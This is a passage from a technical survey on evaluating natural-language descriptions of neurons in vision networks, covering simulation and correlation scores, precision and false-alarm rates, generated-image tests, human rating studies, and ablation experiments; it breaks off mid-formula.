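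Synthetic images are the other remedy, because a tester can generate the plate or the striped pipe instead of hoping to find one in a collection. Räz also proposes entire synthetic datasets with labels for parts and textures as well as objects, though deciding which of these to label would be hard. Generated images carry the generator's biases, but these may do little harm to the labels. LINE's labels, for example, scored about the same on real photographs after Zaigrajew and colleagues switched to a different image generator. A harder problem is that a person or a language model has to think of "round object" as a possible description before a tester can generate a plate to rule it out.

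## Predicting activations from a description

A description can also be used to predict a neuron's activations on pictures that weren't used to write it. If the label "wheel" is right, the neuron should be active on new pictures of wheels and inactive on most others. Tests of this differ in where the new pictures come from, who decides whether a picture fits the label, and how the results become a score. The choice of score matters a great deal, because for the same neuron and label, one common score can be 0.93 while another is 0.18.

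### Neurons whose right description is known

Output neurons are the easiest to test, because researchers can count how often a method finds the name of the neuron's category. Oikarinen and Weng did this for CLIP-Dissect. Hidden neurons have no such names, and for these they claim only "qualitatively good" descriptions.

A method that works on output neurons may not work on hidden ones, which may respond to a texture that has no name, or to both skiing and dogs. Even for output neurons, the category name describes what the neuron was trained to detect, which may differ from what it does detect. For example, a "school bus" neuron may respond mainly to yellow panels.

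Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons to test MAIA on more varied behaviour. Each is a program with a text rule, such as "stripes". Grounded DINO, a model that finds what a text describes, searches the picture for a match, and SAM, a segmentation model, outlines the matching region. The synthetic neuron's activation is Grounded DINO's confidence in the match. Some neurons detect one concept, some detect either of two (trains or instruments), and some detect a concept only when a second one is present, such as a dog with a leash.

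Judges saw the true rule beside two descriptions and chose the one that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's description to a human expert's in 53% of comparisons, and preferred the expert's to MILAN's in 83%. The experts described only a quarter of the neurons. But a forced choice only ranks the descriptions, so the preferred one can still predict activations wrongly. In one example, the rule was "tail" and the choices were "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is clearly better, but a reader who relied on it wouldn't expect the neuron to fire on a rat's bare tail.

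Synthetic neurons are probably easier to describe than real hidden neurons. Their rules come from people's descriptions of real neurons, so the rules leave out anything people couldn't put into words. The researchers also kept only simple concepts that the detector could find. If a method fails on synthetic neurons, it is unlikely to do well on real ones, but success on synthetic neurons is weaker evidence of how it will do on real ones.

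### Simulation

Hidden neurons have no known correct descriptions to compare against, but researchers can record their activations. In simulation, a model predicts a neuron's activations on unseen pictures from the description alone, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real activations. Simulation was first used on language models.

The version for vision networks uses SigLIP, the CLIP-like model, to estimate the probability that each picture shows the described concept. That probability is the predicted activation $s_i$. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations $a_i$ over $n$ pictures:

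$$\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(s_i-\mu_s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s}$$

Here $\mu$ is an average and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. Suppose SigLIP gives four pictures probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for "wheel", and the neuron's activations are 10, 6, 3 and 1. The correlation is 0.94. The two lists can be on different scales, because correlation measures only whether they rise and fall together. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the description doesn't help predict the activations.

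Simulation also works for descriptions with several concepts. A weighted sum such as 3×dog + 2×cat gives a number for every picture. For logical formulas, the software treats the concepts as independent. It multiplies their probabilities for AND, and for OR it computes the probability that at least one of them is present. If a picture has a probability of 0.5 for "wheel" and 0.4 for "clock", the prediction for "wheel OR clock" is $1-0.5\cdot0.6=0.7$.

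*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation scores on 10,000 ImageNet pictures for neurons in the last stage of a ResNet-50 and in the last MLP block of a vision transformer. Linear Explanations, the method that produces weighted sums, scored highest on both, with 0.38 for the ResNet and 0.35 for the transformer. Its descriptions averaged nearly five concepts for the ResNet and two for the transformer. When limited to one concept, it scored 0.24 and 0.30.

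Some of Linear Explanations' lead may be circular, because SigLIP supplied the probabilities used to both fit and test its descriptions. If SigLIP mistakes plates for wheels, a description that depends on this mistake can still score well. A version fitted with the dataset's own labels scored 0.18 on the ResNet with one concept, slightly below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT (both 0.19). It still beat both on the transformer, with 0.27. The two versions may also differ in which concepts they could use, so the shared model may not explain the whole gap between them.

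Having a language model simulate every activation can take a lot of computation. For features of language models, the research group EleutherAI uses a lighter test called detection. A model is given a mix of examples from across a feature's activation range and random inactive ones, and judges from the description which of them activate the feature. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a similar test for models that take both images and text. A model writes a description from up to five top examples, then judges which examples match it in a set of held-out positives and random negatives. The score is F1, as in Meissen and colleagues' measure of label quality.

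Broad labels score too well on this test when the negative examples are random pictures. If all the positive examples for a wheel neuron show streets, "street scene" will separate them from random pictures almost as well as "wheel" does. The negative examples need to include streets without wheels to reveal the error.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose a tester has 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show wheels. A neuron labelled "wheel" fires on 90 of those and on 410 others.

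| | Neuron fires | Neuron is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No wheel | 410 | 9,490 | 9,900 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The neuron fires on 90 of the 100 pictures with wheels, so recall is 0.9, which looks excellent. The false-alarm rate also looks good, since the neuron fires on only 410 of the 9,900 pictures without wheels, or 4.1%. But only 90 of the 500 pictures it fires on contain a wheel, so precision is 0.18. Precision is low because pictures without wheels outnumber pictures with wheels by 99 to 1, the same kind of imbalance as with the Monarch butterfly neuron.

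Other scores for the same neuron vary just as widely. Accuracy is 95.8%, and the AUC is 0.93 if the activation is treated as on or off. The correlation is 0.39, F1 is 0.30 and the IoU is 0.18. The accuracy or the AUC would badly mislead someone who wants to use the neuron as a wheel detector.

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) reports many neurons with high recall but a great many false alarms. The study covered the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier. These neurons already had labels from an automatic method. For each label, the researchers collected pictures from Google Images and compared how often the neuron fired on these with how often it fired on pictures for other labels.

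Neuron 43 had the label "central reservation", the strip that divides the two sides of a large road. It fired on 95.5% of the pictures of central reservations, but also on 85.0% of the other pictures. Counting only activations above 40% of the neuron's maximum reduced the 85.0% to 19.7%, and raising the cut-off to 60% reduced it to 2.9%. A stricter cut-off can also miss some pictures of central reservations.

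Dalal and colleagues define a label's error margin as the share of non-target pictures that activate the neuron above a cut-off. For neuron 62, labelled "buffet", it was 12.4% at a cut-off of 20%. This doesn't support their conclusion that at most about 12% of detections at that level are wrong, because the error margin is a false-alarm rate, which is a share of non-target pictures rather than of detections. In the wheel example, the equivalent figure is 4.1%, yet 82% of the detections are wrong. If one picture in 100 showed a buffet and neuron 62 fired above the cut-off on every buffet picture, an error margin of 12.4% would mean about 1,225 false detections for every 100 correct ones.

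The margins also depend on the pictures. Dalal and colleagues checked them on 1,050 pictures from ADE20K, after paying people to add missing labels. Their statistical test confirmed 72 of 132 combinations of label and cut-off. For "buffet" at the 20% cut-off, the share of false alarms was 25.8%, twice the margin.

Requiring several neurons to fire together reduced false alarms. Neuron 22 fired on 99.4% of skyscraper pictures and 54.9% of other pictures. Neuron 22 and three others fired together on 80.6% of skyscraper pictures and 13.1% of other pictures. This helps detect skyscrapers, but the label then describes the group, and each neuron alone is as unselective as before.

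### Generating pictures from the description

Labelled photographs exist for "skyscraper" but not for most phrases that a language model might write. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for labels by giving the description to an image generator. It then runs the network on the generated pictures and on control photographs from the dataset the network was trained on. If the description is right, the generated pictures should activate the neuron more than the controls do.

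CoSy measures the difference in two ways. The AUC compares each generated picture with each control picture. The mean activation difference (MAD) also takes into account how much more the generated pictures activate the neuron:

$$\text{MAD}=\frac{\bar b-\bar a}{\operatorname{sd}(a)}$$

Here $\bar b$ is the average activation on generated pictures, and $\bar a$ and $\operatorname{sd}(a)$ are the average and standard deviation of activations on control pictures. If a neuron averages 7 on generated pictures of wheels and 1 on control pictures, with a standard deviation of 2 on the control pictures, its MAD is 3. A neuron that has the same average activation on both sets has a MAD of 0.

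Kopf and colleagues checked the procedure on output neurons of four networks. The true category names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, while random names had 0.44 to 0.49. Generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more on average than photographs of the same categories, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. The generator therefore works well for ordinary object names.

Kopf and colleagues then compared three methods on 50 hidden neurons in each of six networks, all from the second-to-last layer. Averaged over the networks, CLIP-Dissect had an AUC of 0.89, INVERT 0.88 and MILAN 0.56. Their average MAD scores were 3.5, 3.0 and 0.4 respectively. INVERT had the highest AUC on four networks and tied with CLIP-Dissect on a fifth, but scored much lower than CLIP-Dissect on the transformer DINO (0.73 against 0.95). INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, as Kopf and colleagues point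 out, so this score favours it.

In a ResNet-18, every method scored lower in early layers than in late ones. FALCON, added for this comparison, did about as badly as MILAN, with AUCs near 0.5. Neurons in early layers often respond to patterns that are hard to describe in words and hard to draw from a description.

A low score can result from a poor description or from the limits of the image generator. MILAN's descriptions included "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which are all hard for an image generator to use. Kopf and colleagues argue that a good description should be understandable, so the failure partly reflects the text. That is fair for "similar patterns", but people understand "white areas", and it may be the right label. A generator may also have seen too few examples of a specialised concept to draw it correctly.

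The generator can also make a wrong label look right. Generated cars nearly always have wheels, so the label "car" would get a high AUC for a neuron that responds to wheels. Exposing the mistake would require pictures of cars without wheels, or wheels without cars.

MAIA's evaluation on real neurons also used generated pictures, but it compared descriptions with each other. For each neuron, GPT-4 received descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and a human expert. From each description, it wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for neutral pictures, making 42 prompts. Another instance of GPT-4 then matched each description with the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. For a good description, these should be the prompts whose pictures activate the neuron most and least. But all the prompts come from the descriptions being compared,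 so if all three miss what the neuron detects, the test may contain no picture of it. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test is informative only if the descriptions lead to relevant pictures.

### Scores that miss a bad label

A score should fall when a label becomes worse. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scores do this by changing a correct label in two ways. The missing labels test marks the concept as absent from a random half of the pictures that show it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test marks the concept as present in as many wrong pictures as there are right ones, which imitates a label that is too broad.

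Suppose a perfect wheel neuron has an activation of 1 on the 100 wheel pictures in a set of 10,000 and 0 on the rest. A narrow label covers 50 of the wheel pictures, and a broad label covers all 100 plus 100 other pictures. The AUC below is the one INVERT and CoSy use, and MAD is the plain difference between the average activation on pictures the label covers and the average on those it doesn't.

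| Score | Right label | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| MAD | 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

As with the neuron that fires on pets, recall does not reveal that the narrow label is too narrow, and precision does not reveal that the broad one is too broad. Because so few of the pictures show wheels, AUC and MAD barely fall for the narrow label, and accuracy barely falls for either.

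Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on simulated neurons and on real ones from vision and language models, and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall in over 90% of cases in every test. Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against recall) passed. For real neurons, correlation fell in over 99% of cases on both tests. When labels were missing, the version of AUC used by CoSy fell in only 53% of cases, and MAD in 60%. Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the pictures, failed both tests.

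Correlation also failed when the researchers computed it on a biased sample. They took 25 pictures from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random, as earlier studies of language models had done. The score then fell for only 60% of real neurons when the label was too broad. A random sample of 25 probably contains few of the pictures that a broad label wrongly includes, so the test mostly checks the top pictures, as a precision test does. The same concern applies to F1 in the lighter tests, which also compare active examples with a few random ones.

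The results were essentially the same when the researchers made labels too broad by using real categories, such as "animal" in place of "dog", rather than random additions, which may seem artificial.

Like LINE's score, CoSy therefore favours narrow labels such as "red bicycle wheels". The control set may contain blue wheels and car wheels that also activate the neuron, but usually too few to lower the score. To detect that a label is too narrow, someone has to check which of the control pictures that activate the neuron fit the description. Generating more pictures of red wheels would not help.

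Passing both tests is only a minimum, so Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well each score separates right labels from wrong ones on neurons with known concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation scored highest (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), F1 and IoU (both 0.81), CoSy's version of AUC (0.76), MAD (0.70), and precision on the top pictures (0.67). Cosine similarity has the added weakness of depending heavily on the neuron's average activation. These results favour correlation, but they come from neurons with known concepts, such as output neurons, and may not hold for a hidden neuron with several triggers.

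### Asking people about more than the top pictures

Most user studies have shown raters only the pictures that activate a neuron most, so they measured precision. *Beyond Top Activations*, which first appeared in 2025 as *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimates the correlation between a neuron's activations and people's judgements across all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. Labelling every picture for every description would be far too expensive, so the estimate is based on a small sample of noisy judgements.

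If wheels appear in one picture in 1,000, a uniform random sample of 180 pictures will usually contain none. The researchers therefore used SigLIP to guess which pictures show the concept, and favoured pictures that contribute most to the correlation, such as those that probably show the concept and strongly activate the neuron. A fifth of the draws were uniform, in case SigLIP was wrong. To correct for the uneven sampling, they weighted each picture by the inverse of its chance of selection. This sampling method reduced the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 13.

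Rater errors are the other difficulty. In a trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, raters were wrong about 23% of the time. If three raters make independent errors at that rate, the majority is still wrong on about 13% of pictures. For a concept in one picture in 1,000, nearly all the "yes" majorities would then be mistakes. Instead of counting votes, the researchers used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the concept $c$ is present given the ratings $R$:

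$$P(c\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid c)\,P(c)}{P(R\mid c)\,P(c)+P(R\mid \text{not }c)\,P(\text{not }c)}$$

The prior $P(c)$ is the probability, before anyone rates the picture, that it contains the concept $c$. With a prior of 0.05, three "yes" votes out of three give a probability of 0.66, but two out of three give only 0.15. The researchers also tried using SigLIP's estimate as the prior. If SigLIP's estimate for a wheel is 0.5, two "yes" votes out of three give 0.77.

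The main study took 100 random neurons from each of the two networks in the simulation test and evaluated five descriptions of each neuron, one from each method. For each of the 1,000 pairs of neuron and description, three raters judged 180 pictures. They saw 15 pictures at a time and selected those that showed the concept. At $0.004 per judgement, each pair cost $2.16 and the whole study cost $2,160. The researchers estimate that random sampling with majority votes would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy. The 2025 version used 90 pictures and two raters per pair, and cost $720 in total.

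The table shows average correlations for one-concept descriptions. The human results use SigLIP's estimates as the prior.

| Method | ResNet-50, simulation | ResNet-50, people | Transformer, simulation | Transformer, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
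| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | not tested | 0.03 | not tested |
| MILAN | 0.09 | not tested | 0.02 | not tested |

Linear Explanations came first throughout. The researchers attribute this to the fact that no other method in the human study tries to fit a neuron's whole range of activations. But SigLIP helped write the method's descriptions, choose the test pictures and interpret the votes. When every picture had the same prior of 0.05, Linear Explanations had a smaller lead over CLIP-Dissect, scoring 0.13 against 0.10 on the ResNet and 0.10 against 0.09 on the transformer. Neither difference was statistically significant, according to the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*. Linear Explanations' lead over the other three methods was significant on both networks.

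A separate test gives Linear Explanations some further support. For each category in three other datasets, the researchers chose the ResNet neuron whose description was closest to the category name and measured how well its activation identified images of that category. On CIFAR-10, the average AUC was 0.79 for Linear Explanations, 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.75 for INVERT and 0.70 for Describe-and-Dissect. On Places365, a dataset of scene images, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect tied at 0.73.

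The methods built on language models did worse than their own evaluations suggested. Bai and colleagues reported that Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions were up to two to four times better than those of other methods, but their raters saw only the pictures that activated each neuron most. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that descriptions based on those pictures are too specific to account for weaker activations, and that the quality of language models' descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was the best description of one neuron, but for others it gave "Undetermined Selectivity", which can't correlate well with a neuron's activations, though it may be more honest than a confident guess.

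The order of the lower-ranked methods is uncertain. In the 2025 version, Describe-and-Dissect beat CLIP-Dissect on the ResNet when every picture had the same prior, and MAIA came third overall by a small margin. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect also ran on older models, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and the small Llama 3.1 8B respectively, so agents built on current models might do better. MAIA's slowness is a more lasting disadvantage, as it would take about 255 hours to describe all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet layer, compared with five minutes for CLIP-Dissect.

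All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the description accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Some of the shortfall comes from the raters, whose agreement with each other was only slightly above chance on the transformer's descriptions and somewhat higher on the ResNet's. Much of it probably comes from the neurons. For example, one ResNet neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could predict its activations well. But a few of the transformer's neurons had correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to fire only on ibex and mountain goats.

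The study covers only late layers of two networks trained on ImageNet. Network Dissection might do better in early layers or on scenes, where its vocabulary fits better. Non-specialist raters may also favour simple descriptions over technical ones.

Some comparisons may not need human judgements. In the trial on Mechanical Turk, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human judgements per neuron with a uniform prior. It was also as accurate as 100 judgements combined with its own estimates, so a smaller human study would add cost without improving the result. With more than about 1,000 judgements per neuron, using human judgements without SigLIP's estimates worked best.

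## Changing neurons and images to test what a neuron does

Even a label that predicts a neuron's activations well doesn't show whether the network uses them, so testing the neuron's causal role requires an intervention. If a network relies on a "wheel" neuron to recognise cars, it should recognise fewer of them when researchers ablate that neuron. Researchers can also paste a wheel into a photograph of a field, which should activate the neuron and might shift the network's answer towards things with wheels.

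### Removing neurons from a scene classifier

In the ski resort experiment, Bau and colleagues studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. They removed one neuron at a time and ranked the neurons by how much each removal worsened the network's recognition of ski resorts in the training pictures. They then removed groups of neurons and tested the network on new pictures. The middle column of the table shows how well the network told ski resorts from other scenes. Ski resorts and other scenes count equally, so a network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50%.

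| Neurons removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 neurons were thus nearly enough on their own to recognise ski resorts. Results were similar across all 365 scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important neurons lowered its score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. The 20 ski-resort neurons also helped the network recognise other scenes. Removing them lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points, but misclassifying every ski resort could account for at most 0.27 points, because ski resorts are only one of the 365 categories.

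This is a weaker test of the labels than it looks, because Bau and colleagues chose the neurons by the effect of removing them and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow, mountains, houses and trees all make sense for a ski resort, but so would "sky", "fence" or "people in coats". Choosing neurons by their labels and predicting what removing them will do would be more convincing.

In the same paper, Bau and colleagues also changed neurons in an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. When they removed the 20 neurons that best matched "tree" from a generator of church scenes, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Switching on 20 "door" neurons added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. The neurons' effects matched their labels but also depended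 on the surroundings.

### Whether networks need selective neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a version of the idea that neurons with neat labels matter most. They measured each neuron's class selectivity, then ablated neurons one at a time. Their selectivity index has the same formula as Madan and colleagues' selectivity score. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all categories and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no relation to the damage from ablating a neuron (a correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the more selective neurons tended to matter less (−0.428).

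Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. When they removed a neuron that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy only fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" category by 50 points. When they removed a wheel neuron from an AlexNet trained on objects, the three categories whose accuracy fell most were all things with wheels.

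For more than half of the neurons in the scene network's last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy in at least one category by more than 10 percentage points. With 365 categories, the largest loss would be above zero by chance alone, but each category had 200 test pictures, so a 23-point loss means the network classified 46 fewer pictures correctly. Selectivity predicted a neuron's largest loss in any one category fairly well. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the earlier finding that selectivity poorly predicts the loss in overall accuracy, so the two papers agree on the measurements and differ mainly in their conclusions.

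Leavitt and Morcos, then at Facebook (now Meta), objected to ablation itself. It can show what happens when a trained network loses a selective neuron, but not whether the network needed to learn such neurons. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, they therefore changed the training objective:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

$\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's neurons. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a mild penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. An index of 0.35 means that a neuron is about 2.1 times as active on the category that activates it most as on the rest, and 0.22 means about 1.6 times. Even when average selectivity fell to 0.12, accuracy was no worse than without the penalty. On CIFAR-10,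 a ResNet-20 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the usual level.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, and a strong reward reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to about 25%. They also checked whether penalising selectivity had merely moved it from single neurons to mixtures of neurons. It had not, since the most selective mixtures they could find also became less selective.

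In a blog post about this work, Meta AI (2020) compares selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel the car. The post reports that less selective networks are more robust to blur and noise but easier to fool with deliberately altered pictures. It concludes that if networks without cat neurons can recognise cats, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons.

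A network whose training discouraged cat neurons has to recognise cats in some other way, but this doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its cat neurons. Class selectivity also differs from having a clear label. A snow neuron may help a network recognise ski resorts, igloos and glaciers, but its class selectivity index is lower than if it responded to only one of them. Morcos and colleagues say they did not study selectivity for features of this kind.

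A later paper by some of the same researchers, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), narrows the disagreement. They ablated neurons in ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle stages of the network, this did less damage than ablating neurons at random, but in the last stage it did more. Most neurons with object labels are in late layers, so these labels, which people find most interesting, may belong to neurons that matter.

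Ranadive and colleagues also suggest that the selective neurons in earlier layers are left over from an early phase of training in which the network used them as crude shortcuts. Selectivity in those layers rose sharply at the start of training and then fell. Penalising it strongly from the beginning left the network permanently less accurate, but starting the penalty after one pass through the training images did little harm.

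### Removing neurons by their descriptions

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to test whether neurons with certain kinds of description matter more to a network's accuracy. They described the neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and scored each description in seven ways, such as by its length or number of adjectives. They then removed the neurons in order of score, 2% at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing neurons in random order.

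Neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions mattered more than random ones, while those whose descriptions combined very different things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", mattered less. But adjectives were most common in descriptions of neurons in early layers, and unrelated pairs were most common in late ones. Everything the network computes passes through the early layers, which also have fewer neurons, so some of the difference probably comes from the neurons' layer rather than what they respond to.

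Their experiment with misleading text is a better test because it uses the labels to predict which removals will help. They trained a new ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet categories and printed the category's name in the corner of half the training pictures. In the test pictures, the printed name was random and usually wrong. The network got 58.8% of these test pictures right, compared with 69.9% of pictures without the misleading text.

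Of the 1,024 neurons examined, 300 had MILAN descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter". Hernandez and colleagues removed these neurons one at a time, starting with those that mattered least for ordinary pictures. Removing 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points, to 63.7%. Applying the same procedure to all neurons, whatever their descriptions, raised it by less than one point. The descriptions had therefore identified neurons that carried the unwanted cue.

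The repair recovered less than half of the 11.1 points lost to the misleading text. Hernandez and colleagues also used the misleading pictures to decide when to stop removing neurons. Someone without such pictures would need a different stopping rule, and the gain with such a rule was 3.1 points.

### Pasting objects into pictures

A formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" can be used to design an experiment that edits pictures and needs no access to the network's internals. Mu and Andreas studied the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, where a single weight connects each neuron to each category. They looked for neurons that contributed strongly to a category but had a suspicious formula, and edited pictures to exploit it. They then showed the same pictures to three other networks to see how general the effects were.

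The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes to the category "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a swimming hole blue, the predictions of the ResNet-18, an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 changed to "grotto", and that of a DenseNet-161 changed to "hot spring". Another neuron has the formula "washer OR laundromat OR viaduct" and contributes to "viaduct". An edit based on this formula changed the prediction for an image of a forest path to "viaduct" in three of the networks and to "laundromat" in the DenseNet.

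A third edit transferred much less well to other networks. One neuron contributes to the class "clean room" (a dust-free laboratory) but also responds to ice and igloos. With an igloo pasted into a corridor, the ResNet-18 classified the image as "clean room", as the formula predicted. The AlexNet classified it as "alcove", the ResNet-50 as "igloo", and the DenseNet still as "corridor". Mu and Andreas regard the "clean room" result as a quirk of the ResNet-18.

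Hernandez and colleagues did the same with a neuron that MILAN had described as responding to both animals and vehicles. Pasting a military vehicle into an unrelated picture made the network classify the picture as "amphibian". This is impressive for a description in plain words, but the pictures published in both papers are chosen examples, so they don't show how often such edits fail.

These edits also change the activations of many other neurons, so they can't prove that the neuron with the formula caused the new answer. Blue water also changed the answers of three networks that don't contain that neuron. Those networks may have similar neurons, or all four may have learned from the same training pictures that swimming holes are seldom blue. A stricter test would paste in the igloo while holding the neuron at its original activation. If the network answered "corridor" again, the igloo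 would have changed the answer through that neuron. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof.

If a neuron's label is right, removing the named object from an image should lower the neuron's activation. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to erase volcanoes from pictures that activated a ResNet-50 neuron with that label, and the activation fell almost to zero. Erasing steam trains had the same effect on another neuron. This is good evidence that the named object activates the neuron, rather than the landscape around it, but it doesn't test whether the network uses the activation.

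### Why ablation can mislead

Suppose a network outputs "car" whenever the evidence for it exceeds 3, and two duplicate "wheel" neurons each add 4. Removing either neuron leaves 4, so the output stays the same, but removing both leaves 0 and changes it. Tested one at a time, both neurons look useless, although the network needs at least one of them to output "car". *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports such cases in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where removing two neurons together could do more damage than the two separate removals combined.

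Self-repair, which Gandelsman and colleagues reported in CLIP, can also hide part of a neuron's effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of language models, argues that the opposing effect is present before any neuron is removed, although the name "self-repair" suggests a reaction to damage. If a "wheel" neuron adds 4 to the score for "car" and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the "wheel" neuron adds, together they add 2. Removing the "wheel" neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4, even though the later neuron still follows the same rule.

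Both problems make a neuron look less important than it is, but replacing its activation with zero can make it look more important than it is. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing an activation with a fixed value. The network loses the information that the activation carried (deletion), and only this effect measures what the neuron contributed. The network may also receive false information (spoofing).

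For example, suppose a neuron's output $a$ is 10 on the 10% of pictures with wheels and 6 on all others, and a later neuron computes $a-6$. Setting $a$ to zero makes the later neuron wrong by 10 on wheel pictures and by 6 on the rest, an average squared error of 42.4. Setting $a$ to its average, 6.4, gives an average squared error of only 1.44. Both replacements remove all information about wheels, so nearly all of the error from using zero arises because zero is far below the neuron's usual outputs.

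Li and Janson propose using the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal L\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's usual output on input $X$, $M(X,a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal L$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. In the example, the best constant is the average, but in a real network it may be another value, which software has to search for. In a test on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2, a small language model, the task was to complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, fixing it at the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as fixing it at zero and 33.0% as much as fixing it at its average.

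Those percentages may not apply to image networks with ReLU, where zero is often a neuron's most common value. If a wheel neuron outputs 10 on a tenth of the pictures and 0 on the rest, its average is 1, and fixing it there adds a weak wheel signal to every picture. Morcos and colleagues found that averages hurt their networks more than zeros, so they used zeros. But zero isn't neutral for such a neuron either, because later layers receive the same signal from it as when there is no wheel. A sensible precaution is to repeat an experiment with a different replacement value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does for language models.

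### Tests on vision transformers

Some recent work on transformers intervenes on circuits, which are sets of connected neurons or other components, instead of on single neurons. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that ablating the circuits it found in vision transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while ablating the same number of random components lowered it by 0.81. Random components are a weak baseline, because many may hardly be active on the pictures used. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the Vi-CD method finds the individual connections that make up a circuit in a vision transformer and can use them to steer the model.

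Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, asked whether the individual neurons that respond to a problem are the ones to fix. They studied a transformer for radar images of the Earth, which are degraded by a grainy noise called speckle. The model receives a quarter of an image's patches and reconstructs the rest. Its score is the correlation between the reconstructed and true pixels.

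Their method is the reverse of ablation. They ran the model on a clean scene and on the same scene with speckle, then replaced chosen activations in the noisy run with those from the clean run. If $r_{\text{clean}}$ and $r_{\text{noisy}}$ are the two scores and $r_{\text{restored}}$ is the score after the replacement, the share of the loss that comes back is

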